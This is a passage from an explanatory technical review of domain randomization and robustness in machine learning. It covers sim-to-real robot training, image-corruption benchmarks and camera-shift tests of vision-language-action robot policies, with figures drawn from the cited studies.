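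BayRn, from Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, ignores the movements and uses only the real robot's score. With φ standing for the settings of the distribution, such as the average and variance of a mass, it solves two nested problems:

inner: θ*(φ) = the policy with the highest average return in simulation, with parameters drawn from the distribution φ
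outer: φ* = the φ whose policy θ*(φ) has the highest return on the real robot

To test one φ, the developer must train a policy and run it on the robot. BayRn therefore fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the real score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. The model needs about five to ten policies before its predictions are useful. Muratore's team adjusted eight numbers for a pendulum robot (the average and variance of two masses and two lengths), and also achieved transfer on an arm that swings a ball into a cup.

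BayRn may settle on physically wrong values that happen to produce a good policy, which can be an advantage when no simulator setting reproduces reality. However, both methods fit the robot and room used in the real runs. If the lab's camera hangs at 1.20 metres in every run, neither method gives a reason to train with the camera at 1.35 metres.

### A walking robot that transferred without randomization

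Vision models seem to need random variation badly. Akkaya's team trained one model with it and one without. The model trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulated images and 129° in real ones, compared with 7° and 8° for the model trained with it. The need to vary a robot's physics is less clear.

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace (in a pace, both legs on one side swing together). Earlier researchers had failed to transfer such gaits directly to the same model of robot, but Xie's policies transferred without any randomization of the physics.

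To find out how much error the policies could tolerate, Xie's team increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. They trained three policies per gait and tested all of them in simulation, but tested only one per gait on the real robot to avoid damaging it. On the real robot, the trotting policy tolerated an extra 10 kilograms and a delay of 16 milliseconds, close to the simulated averages of 9 kilograms and 17 milliseconds. The pacing policy tolerated an extra 20 kilograms in simulation but only 8 on the real robot. Both still had plenty of margin, because the robot's real delay was under 4 milliseconds and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is usually within 5% of the true value.

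The team then changed two design choices to resemble the earlier, unsuccessful work. They removed the estimate of the body's velocity from the inputs to one set of pacing policies, and made the joint controllers four times as stiff for one set of trotting policies. Both designs failed on the real robot, even when the team randomized mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay in training. Without the velocity estimate, the robot often fell sideways, and adding sideways pushes to the training did not help. With stiff joints, it stumbled when a foot touched the ground later than expected. Widening the randomization ranges would not have addressed the cause of these failures, which was the design.

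Randomization did help with a specific weakness, sensitivity to delay. The original policies failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and nothing else randomized, tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. But randomizing all four parameters in the working trot design reduced its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

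Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only parameters that tests have shown to matter. They also warn that other robots may differ. ANYmal needed a better model of its motors, and the Minitaur has delays so long that its developers had to randomize them. Running and jumping would probably also widen the gap between simulator and robot. The study shows that randomization can be unnecessary for a well-measured robot with a short delay and moderate gaits. It provides little evidence about a robot whose conditions of use nobody has measured, and it did not test tolerance to slippery ground.

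### What excess variation costs

A policy that cannot detect which conditions it is in has to choose actions that are safe in many of them. For example, two fingers hold a part by friction only if each presses with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the part's weight and μ is the friction coefficient. A part weighing 2 newtons needs 2 newtons per finger when μ is 0.5, and 10 newtons when μ is 0.1. If the training range extends down to 0.1 and training penalizes dropping a part much more than squeezing it, the arm will learn to press with 10 newtons every time, and may dent soft parts that needed only 2. The Laikago's lower top speed probably has a similar cause.

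Chebotar and colleagues also describe policies trained on a wide range as conservative. In a simulated test, the robot learned to open a drawer when the cabinet's sideways position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, it reached the handle but never opened the drawer. This looks more like unfinished learning than caution, because the policy received the handle's position as an input and could in principle have handled every case. The policy had a small network and only 200 rounds of training. More training might have solved this problem, but no amount would help an arm that cannot sense friction.

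Training for one kind of robustness can also reduce another. The clearest figures come from Xie's two flawed designs, averaged over three policies each:

| Policy | Extra mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Uphill slope | Downhill slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 | 12 | 22 | 4° | 7° |
| Same, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | 4° | 9° |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 | 17 | 18 | 10° | 5° |
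| Same, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 | 12° | 1° |

Tolerance to delay more than doubled in both cases, while tolerance to pushes and extra mass fell, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. Some of these differences are uncertain because the three stiff-jointed policies trained without randomization varied widely in how much mass they could carry. Both designs also failed on the real robot, so the figures may not apply to a good design.

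A simple model of balance shows why delay and pushes might conflict. Let x be how far the robot leans from its intended position, and let the controller correct the lean at a rate k after a delay τ. With a constant push F,

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ) + F.

The robot settles at a lean of F/k, so a large k resists pushes better. But the correction becomes unstable when kτ exceeds π/2, because the robot keeps reacting to a lean it has already corrected. A controller that must survive 38 milliseconds of delay instead of 12 can therefore use a k at most about a third as large, and at that limit the same push moves the robot three times as far. The real robot never has such a delay, so it doesn't benefit from the extra tolerance.

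Variation can also remove information that the task needs, as with handwritten 6s and 9s. If both digits rotate by less than 90° either way, they never look the same. With rotations of up to 180°, every picture of a 6 could equally be a picture of a 9, and no classifier can tell them apart better than chance.

Average accuracy can hide this damage. Imagine a classifier that recognizes every digit 80% of the time because some pictures are sideways. After training with full rotation, it recognizes eight digits 95% of the time but 6 and 9 only 50% of the time. Its average rises from 80% to 86%, so a developer who doesn't check each digit will think full rotation was an improvement.

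Developers can do similar damage in a simulator by drawing related parameters independently. If the arm trains on parts whose weight is unrelated to their size, it learns to ignore size when choosing its grip, even though larger parts in a real factory are usually heavier. Lee recommends ranges that preserve such dependencies. SimOpt's Gaussian can represent them, but Akkaya and Tiboni drew almost every parameter separately.

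### Policies that work out their conditions

Many of these drawbacks shrink if the policy can identify its current conditions and adjust. An arm with memory and a sense of touch could start with a light grip, detect that the part is slipping and press harder. In the balance model, a controller that could estimate the delay would use a large k whenever the delay was short. Peng's recurrent network probably adjusted to the puck's friction in a similar way.

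Akkaya and colleagues tested their Rubik's Cube policy for such adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they changed the simulated physics partway through a trial, the next flips took longer and failed more often, and then the policy recovered. It also adjusted over time to a joint that stopped working, though never completely. Part of the slow start came from the cube's random position at the beginning of each trial. Wiping the policy's memory later in a trial caused a much smaller delay.

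The team also trained a separate small network to predict physical parameters, such as the cube's size and mass, from the policy's memory. They had not trained the policy to store either one. At the start of a trial, the network's predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy for mass reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

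Later robots rely heavily on this ability. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot from 2021 that estimates its conditions from recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. They also describe a humanoid from 2024 whose policy handled disturbances outdoors without further training. Xie's policies had no memory, so their drop in speed may overstate how much the same ranges would slow a current robot.

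Wide ranges still cause problems for policies with memory, though. The policy has to act before it knows its conditions, and Akkaya's hand was most likely to drop the cube early in a trial. Lee points out that the history must also contain informative measurements, and training must teach the policy to use them. Training at a single camera height, for example, doesn't teach a policy to infer the height. Memory also doesn't solve the problem of learning from very wide ranges. Tiboni's policies received a short history of states and actions, but those trained on the full range from the start still learned nothing.

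### Current practice

In lecture notes from autumn 2026, Lee advises measuring the important physics first and then randomizing around whatever remains uncertain. For example, many simulators pause the physics while the policy computes its next action, so a simulated robot reacts instantly. Lee recommends measuring the real delay from sensor to motor and how much it varies, then reproducing both in the simulator. Developers should then test the policy under normal conditions and under settings left out of training, to see how much performance was lost in making it more robust.

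Developers still choose ranges mostly by trial and error, He and Xu found in their survey of work up to November 2026. They add that researchers have yet to use properly matched comparisons to separate the contributions of randomization, better simulators and adaptation. Trial and error has become faster, though. Xie's policies took six to eight hours each to train, but by 2022 another team had trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. At that speed, a developer can train at ten different widths and compare the results.

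Theory offers little guidance about width so far. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that randomized training finds the best controller for a class of simple linear systems. But the proof requires a starting controller that already stabilizes every system in the range, and the range must be less than 1/50,000 wide, measured in the coefficients of the system's equations, which is far narrower than practical ranges. The paper's experiments do support the common practice of drawing new parameter values at every training step instead of reusing a fixed set.

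Measuring first works best for properties of the robot itself, such as its motors, joints and internal delays. It can make matters worse for conditions that depend on where the robot is used. If the developers of the factory arm measured their camera's height to the nearest millimetre and randomized only around the remaining uncertainty, they would train on a range a few millimetres wide. To choose a useful range, they would need to know how high cameras are mounted in other factories.

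## Image models: does robustness carry over to corruptions left out of training?

Developers can set ranges only for the factors on their list. To learn how a model handles other factors, researchers leave one out of training and then test the model on it. This is easiest with images, because software can add any amount of noise, blur or fog to a photograph. Researchers call such artificial damage a *corruption*.

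Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained nine networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, where guessing is right about 6% of the time. Each network saw only one kind of image during training, such as ordinary colour photographs, blurred ones or noisy ones. The networks trained on a corruption did much better than people on that corruption. On other corruptions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others.

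Two of the corruptions look much alike to people. Uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of corruption didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on everything except one kind of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image they were trained on, but only 11–14% on the noise left out, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

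The coverage theorem does not predict this failure, since both kinds of noise have some variance in every direction. But salt-and-pepper noise makes large changes that depend on how bright the pixel was, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. With noise this strong, a network probably learns to filter out one noise pattern instead of becoming less sensitive in general.

### Similarity to the training images

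A network can become robust to a corruption left out of its training, provided the training included something that looked similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give the example of motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Some training methods overlay slightly shifted copies of a picture, which makes it look blurred. Networks trained this way handled motion blur much better than ordinary ones, while networks trained with colour changes did not. Researchers usually remove the test corruptions from the training data, but this does not remove other changes that look similar to them.

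Mintun and colleagues measure the resemblance by treating each way of altering an image as a point in space:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and use the activity of its last hidden layer, f̂(x), as a description of image x.
2. For an alteration t, such as a particular rotation, apply it to 100 images and average the change in their descriptions: f(t) = average of f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x).
3. Average f(c) over 100 random examples c of the test corruption, to find the corruption's centre.
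4. Draw 100,000 alterations from the training method and find the one closest to that centre.

The distance in the last step is the *Minimal Sample Distance*:

MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where A is the set of alterations drawn from the training method. Suppose the descriptions have only two numbers, a blur has its centre at (3, 0), and a training method produces alterations at (0, 4), (3, 1) and (−2, 0). Their distances from the blur are 5, 1 and 5, so the MSD is 1. The average of the three alterations is much further away, at a distance of about 3.1.

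Mintun and colleagues chose the nearest alteration because an average would hide the effect of rare training examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, which suggests that a network can learn to handle a corruption from rare examples.

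They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic alterations, and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between MSD and test error was above 0.6 (it would be 1 if the two rankings were identical). Brightness was one of the exceptions.

This suggested that methods that score well on a benchmark might do worse on corruptions that look different. The usual benchmark was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to ImageNet photographs. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary classifier had about the same error rate on the new set (57.7%) as on the old one (58.1%). The table shows how many percentage points each training method cut from these error rates.

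| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen edits) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (layered random edits) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise learned by an adversary) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (edits made inside a network) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
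| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept three-fifths. AugMix uses a wider variety of edits, so one of them is more likely to resemble a new corruption. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, so it was not simply harder.

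Averages over a benchmark also depend heavily on which corruptions it contains. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error by 31 points on one new kind of noise, but by only about 2 on a pattern called inverse sparkles. If the new set had left out two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done no better than ordinary training.

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a patch of each training image and leaves the rest clean, gave a more encouraging result than those of Geirhos and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error on a kind of noise left out of training from 42.9% to 9.0%, so training on one kind of noise can sometimes protect against another. Leaving part of each image clean may keep the network from specialising in a single kind of noise.

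Developers can calculate the MSD only for corruptions they can already produce, and they could train on those directly. Adding many dissimilar alterations to training raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it, so for simple image edits, a broad mixture is a sensible default when the corruptions are unknown.

### Pose, size and other natural factors

Real objects also vary in ways that are hard to imitate by editing pixels. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) placed 3D models of objects, 50 from each of 54 classes, in front of photographic backgrounds. They further trained 11 pretrained vision models on pictures in which each factor had one typical value, such as an upright pose. The models recognised 82.7% of new objects shown in the typical way. The table shows the models' average loss of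 accuracy, in percentage points, when one factor changed.

| Factor changed in the test | Never varied in training | Varied in training for half the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| Background | 22.1 | 46.2 |
| Size | 20.2 | 47.9 |
| Position | 6.4 | 45.9 |
| Lighting colour | 3.2 | 49.7 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in position and lighting colour caused little trouble because ordinary augmentation can imitate them by shifting a picture or changing its colours. Showing the back of a chair, by contrast, requires a 3D model of it.

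As in Rajput's tests, varying one factor gave some protection against the others, but here the protection was slight. When half of the training objects varied in one factor, the losses from the other factors shrank by 1–3 points on average, which is little help against a loss of 50. Position and lighting colour helped each other most, and pose gained the least from variation in other factors.

The second column of losses shows that incomplete variation can be worse than none. When only half the classes varied in lighting colour, the loss rose from 3 points to 50. Unusual lighting appeared only with certain classes, so the models probably learned to treat it as a sign that an object belonged to one of them. In a related test, where every class could vary but only 5% of individual objects did, the losses for position and lighting colour rose to almost 40 points.

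These results are consistent with Mintun's finding that rare examples are enough, because Mintun's team could apply an alteration to any training image, so the alterations weren't tied to particular objects or classes. Developers who can include only a little variation should therefore spread it over everything the model has to recognise. Even then, some factors need a lot of variation. When every object varied, large losses for pose and size remained even when half of all the pictures showed unusual values.

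### Choosing what to randomize between environments

When data come from several environments, such as hospitals or wildlife cameras, developers can look at what differs between them and randomize it. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that they should randomize only some of these differences. They sort the features of an image by whether they help to predict the label and whether they differ between environments. For slides of tissue that may contain a tumour, the four kinds are roughly these:

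| | Similar in every environment | Differs between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | Basic shape of tumour cells | Signs of how advanced the cancer is |
| Doesn't help | Orientation of the slide | Colour of the stain |

A *targeted augmentation* randomizes only the features in the bottom right cell. Generic augmentations, such as flipping the picture, mostly vary features that already vary within each hospital. They help the model learn more from limited data but do little about differences between hospitals. Randomizing everything that differs between hospitals would also destroy the signs of advanced cancer, which help the model at every hospital.

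When training covers few environments, stain colour can be predictive by coincidence. For example, if the hospital with the darkest stain also treats the most advanced cancers, a model can use the stain to guess how advanced a cancer is. More slides from the same hospitals would not correct this.

Gao and colleagues calculate the cost in a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training environments. Let p be the number of features that differ between environments, and let K be the extra error in new environments from ignoring all of them. On average, the extra error is then

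- at least K(1 − D/p) with no augmentation or a generic one, if D is smaller than p
- exactly K if the augmentation randomizes everything that differs
- at most a quantity that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with a targeted augmentation, once D is large enough.

For example, suppose 5 useful features and 500 useless ones vary ten times as much between environments as within them. With 200 training environments, the extra error is at least 60% of K without augmentation, but at most about 6% of K with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation removes 500 unknowns, so only five remain to be estimated from the environments. IRM needs more environments than unstable features for a similar reason.

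Gao's team tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides. Hospitals dye the slides with two stains, hematoxylin and eosin, but the resulting colours differ between hospitals. The targeted augmentation randomly changes the strength of these two stains without changing the shapes of the cells. The networks were trained on slides from three hospitals to classify small patches by whether they contained a tumour. Each figure in the table averages 20 training runs.

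| Training | Accuracy in the training hospitals | Accuracy in a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| IRM | 88.0% | 62.4% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| RandAugment (random generic edits) | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Random stain colour | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Randomizing the stain removed almost three-quarters of the errors in the new hospital and also raised accuracy in the training hospitals. IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training, which is unsurprising with only three hospitals. The augmentation had an advantage over IRM because pathology researchers already knew that stain colours differ and had developed a way to vary them.

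An experiment with wildlife photographs shows why training should preserve background differences that help recognition. Gao's team cut animals out of pictures from 243 automatic cameras and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They scored species recognition at new cameras with an average over species that counts both missed animals and false alarms. Random backgrounds raised the score from 30.2% to 34.7%, and using only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed the same species raised it to 36.5%. These backgrounds still reveal the habitat, which is a useful clue when the animal is blurred or half hidden. With bird recordings, keeping each call within its own region made a larger difference, scoring 37.8% against 33.7% without that restriction.

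### Learning the variation from examples

Targeted augmentation requires an expert who knows what to randomize, and several teams have tried to learn this from data instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, use the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The strengths of the waves mostly determine the picture's overall colours and textures, and their positions determine its outlines. The method mixes the wave strengths of a labelled picture with those of a picture from another environment, keeps the labelled picture's wave positions, and then blends in some pixels from the second picture. This gives a slide from one hospital some of the look of another hospital's slides, without anyone having to specify stains as a factor to vary.

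Wang's full method reached 96.3% accuracy in the new hospital of Camelyon17. But most of the improvement over Gao's unaugmented network came from first training on unlabelled pictures, including some from the new environment. Wang's network already reached 91.4% without the new augmentation. Blending pixels alone reduced this to 69.8%, while mixing only the wave strengths raised it to 95.3%. On the wildlife photographs, the full method scored 36.3%, about the same as Gao's hand-designed augmentation. The method therefore seems able to replace the expert's knowledge of the shift, but only if developers already have pictures from the place where they will use the model.

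*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) takes a different approach and trains a separate network to produce the variation. To learn about snow, for example, this network needs one set of pictures taken in clear weather and another taken in snow. They don't need labels and don't have to show the same scenes. The result is a function G(x, δ), which adds snow to a picture x in an amount and style set by δ. The classifier, with weights w, then trains on the most difficult versions:

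minimise over w the average of max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w),

where ℓ is the error on the correct label y. Finding the exact maximum is hard, so one version of the method tries ten random values of δ and trains on the worst.

The most interesting test used pictures of traffic signs, with the severity of bad conditions graded from level 0 (none) to level 5. The network G learned from levels 0 and 2, and the classifiers were tested at levels up to 5. The classifiers in the two comparison columns had also trained on labelled pictures from level 2, which should have given them an advantage.

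| Condition at level 5 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Learned variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |

At level 3, close to what the comparison classifiers had been trained on, the advantage in snow over ordinary training was only 1.5 points. The method is therefore most useful when developers have pictures of mild conditions and expect severe ones. A network that learned about brightness from ten ImageNet classes also improved a classifier for 50 other classes, raising its accuracy under changed brightness from 26.9% to 53.0%.

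In effect, learned variation extends the range of a factor, but somebody still has to think of snow and collect pictures of it.

### Pretraining on images from the web

Many developers now start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. These images vary in many ways that nobody listed, so pretraining may provide much of the coverage that developers once had to design.

Gao's results support this for stain colour. The networks in the Camelyon17 table started from random weights, and randomizing the stain improved their accuracy in the new hospital by 25 points. The choice of what to vary made a much smaller difference when the team fine-tuned CLIP, which OpenAI had pretrained on about 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP reached 96.0% in the new hospital without augmentation, and randomizing the stain added only 1.1 points. On the wildlife photographs, the gain from targeted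 augmentation fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 with CLIP.

Pretrained models might do well on robustness tests simply because their training data included similar corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed images like those in ImageNet-C, so these corruptions are not new to a model trained on LAION.

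However, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that resemblance to the test pictures cannot be the whole explanation. When CLIP was retrained without the training pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's pictures are, its performance did not fall significantly. This doesn't prove that CLIP can handle a factor it has never seen, because a web collection probably still contains many other drawings after the closest matches to a set of test drawings are removed.

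Li and colleagues therefore designed six strange distortions that should be rare even on the web. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, one covers it with stickers, and one breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied the distortions at five strengths and tested 58 models on 16 categories. They also fine-tuned one large pretrained model on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions, to see how much accuracy it could gain.

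| Distortion | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Before this fine-tuning, the model averaged 57%, although it had probably seen few pictures like these. In 2018, Geirhos's networks scored 11–14% on an unfamiliar type of noise, also with 16 categories. The comparison is rough because the distortions differ, but large pretrained models do much better under unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and did far better on the other three, whereas in 2018 people had done better than networks on most corruptions.

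Training on the right distortions still raised the average from 57% to 88%, with almost no loss on clean pictures, so the choice of which factors to vary still mattered after pretraining. Some of the 57% may also come from pretraining pictures that resemble the test distortions, such as photo mosaics and glitch art from the web. Mintun's results suggest that a few such pictures could be enough to improve robustness.

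Pretraining helps less with factors that seldom vary in web images. Fine-tuned CLIP lost 51 points in Ibrahim's pose test, no better than the average of the 11 models. Ibrahim's team found similar losses in CLIP without fine-tuning, including a version pretrained on two billion LAION pictures. People mostly photograph chairs standing upright, so even billions of pictures may contain few chairs lying on their backs. These models are from 2022 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Still, developers who start from a pretrained model can probably spend less effort on noise, blur and colour, and more on unusual viewpoints and on conditions specific to their own equipment, which rarely appear in online photos.

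## Robots: what happens when an unvaried condition changes

A deployed robot's camera may be in a new position, or its arm may start a task in an unfamiliar pose. Researchers have measured how much such changes affect VLA models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In the standard version, the camera and lighting are the same in training and testing, and recent models succeed in more than 95% of trials.

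*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks in seven ways to create 10,030 new ones. It tested ten models, some versions of the same design, that had not trained on the altered scenes. Eleven months later, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the same tasks. The table shows average success.

| What changes | How | Ten earlier models | Six newer models |
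|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 26.1% | 58.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | Different joint angles | 26.6% | 60.4% |
| Image quality | Blur, fog, distortion | 49.1% | 82.5% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| Instruction | Reworded by a language model | 62.8% | 84.3% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 67.1% | 95.4% |
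| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 71.6% | 87.8% |

The ten earlier models averaged 91% on the ordinary tasks, so moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose made most attempts fail. The newer models do much better on everything, but the same two changes still hurt them most. Only three of the six newer models meet Wang and colleagues' strictest standard for following the official test procedure. Those three alone average nearly the same, 59.9% for the camera and 61.9% for the starting pose.

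The ranking depends partly on how much each condition changed, and no common scale exists for comparing a change in camera angle with a change in a lamp's colour. Fei's team moved the camera around the scene by as much as 75°, whereas the factory arm's camera hangs only an eighth higher than in training. Fei's team also removed tasks that most of the early models could solve, so the scores understate how often a model would succeed after a random change.

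The starting-pose tests use the same robot and change only its initial joint angles, although Wang and colleagues describe them as changes to the robot's "appearance or embodiment". A policy trained on demonstrations that begin in one pose has few examples of how to reach an object from anywhere else.

### Robustness that comes from ignoring the input

The early models tolerated reworded instructions partly because they ignored the instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, one of the best models, OpenVLA-OFT, still did about as well on tasks that involve picking up a named object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object. Each training scene had been paired with only one request, so the model could succeed without using the words.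 Wording is a nuisance factor and the requested object is not, so a model should ignore only the first, but a model that ignores both will still pass a test of rewording.

Newer models still have trouble with reworded instructions. Wang's team also used LIBERO-Para, a separate set of paraphrased instructions. Average success was 70.9%, and one model fell from 97% on the ordinary tasks to 51%. Average success on the reworded instructions in the table was 84.3%, so two tests of what seems to be the same factor can give quite different results.

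A well-placed sensor can also make a factor matter less. Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, which moves with the gripper and keeps the same view of it wherever the main camera is. When the main camera was moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with both cameras succeeded in 55.6% of tasks, compared with 10.4% for a version without the wrist camera. When the main camera's image was blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks.

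Two changes together can also reduce success more than their separate effects predict. Suppose moving the camera leaves 60% of a model's successes and changing the starting pose leaves 40%. If the two effects were independent, both changes together would leave 24%. Fei's team tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and found that success consistently fell below what independence predicts. A developer who tests one factor at a time will therefore overestimate success at a site where several factors differ.

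### Varying six factors and leaving out the seventh

Fei's team then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that varied the camera, lighting, background, image quality, wording and surrounding objects, but not the arm's starting pose. They had made the demonstrations by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful ones. This method works when the walls change colour but would mostly fail if the arm started somewhere else.

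Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes and from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes of starting pose. The model therefore became slightly more robust to changes in starting pose, which training had not varied, as Rajput's and Ibrahim's networks did with their unvaried factors, but it still failed more than two-thirds of those tasks. The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only about 5°, so the camera result only shows how well the model performs inside its training range.

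This is some of the clearest evidence in robotics that training has to vary the factor that will change in deployment. It also shows the risk of choosing factors because they are convenient to vary. The omitted factor was one of the two that had hurt performance most, but a developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen it rise from 67.9% to 79.5% and might have stopped there.

### Comparing the later scores

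Several teams have since reported higher scores on LIBERO-Plus, but they did not all run the same test. The table's figure for π0.5 combines Wang's results for all seven kinds of change, weighted by the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues report 85.3% for π0.5, the best of their six models, but that average leaves out the reworded instructions.

| System | Altered tasks in the test | Altered scenes in training | Success |
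|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | All 10,030 | No | 69.6% |
| Leap-VLA | All 10,030 | No | 69.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | All 10,030 | Yes | 79.5% |
| π0.5 | All 10,030, three times | No | 84.4% |
| Language-model agent | 120, mostly hard | No | 86.7% |
| Same agent with a demonstration | The same 120 | No | 95.8% |

Leap-VLA (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has almost the same total score as OpenVLA-OFT from a year earlier, but nearly opposite strengths. It succeeded in 77.2% of tasks with a moved camera, compared with 56.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, and in 68.4% with a new starting pose, compared with 31.9%. Under changed lighting, it succeeded in only 53.5%, compared with 88.7% for OpenVLA-OFT.

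Leap-VLA includes a small vision network trained on 73 million frames of robot video to predict movement and depth. Yang and colleagues think the model relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training scenes. Their explanation fits the scores, although they did not test the model on these tasks without the video training. Whatever the cause, two models with the same average can need different additions to their training. A developer choosing between them can ignore the average and compare their scores under the conditions likely to change on site.

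### Telling the policy where the camera is

The factory arm's error follows from simple geometry. Suppose a camera with focal length f looks straight down from height h. A part at a horizontal distance x from the point below the camera appears in the image at a distance

u = f·x/h

from the centre. A policy trained only at h = 1.20 metres can learn the rule x = 1.20·u/f. At the factory h is 1.35 metres, so the policy's estimate is 1.20/1.35, or 89%, of the true distance. For a part 30 centimetres from the centre, the gripper closes 3.3 centimetres short.

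If the policy receives h as an input, it can use the correct rule, x = h·u/f, at any height. But it cannot learn that rule from data in which h never changes, because a network that ignores h fits the data equally well. The developer still needs to vary h somewhat in training, though a policy that receives h should need fewer heights than one that has to estimate h from the picture.

*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to π0.5. An additional network receives the colours in each small patch of an image and the lines of sight along which the camera sees them, calculated from the camera's position, direction and lens. The network learns to combine all the camera views into one description of the scene by predicting what other cameras see. The wrist cameras pass through many positions as the arms move, so they provided varied viewpoints without the team having to collect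 demonstrations from extra camera positions.

They moved the cameras on 16 simulated two-armed tasks and three real ones:

| Policy | Simulation, familiar cameras | Simulation, moved cameras | Real robot, familiar cameras | Real robot, moved cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.9% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| VersaCamVLA | 53.4% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 58.3% |

In simulation, moving the cameras lowered π0.5's success rate by 16.0 points and VersaCamVLA's by 0.8. The rise on the real robot is probably due to chance. Removing the special use of wrist cameras lowered the simulated success rate with moved cameras to 48.8%, so most of the benefit does not depend on that use.

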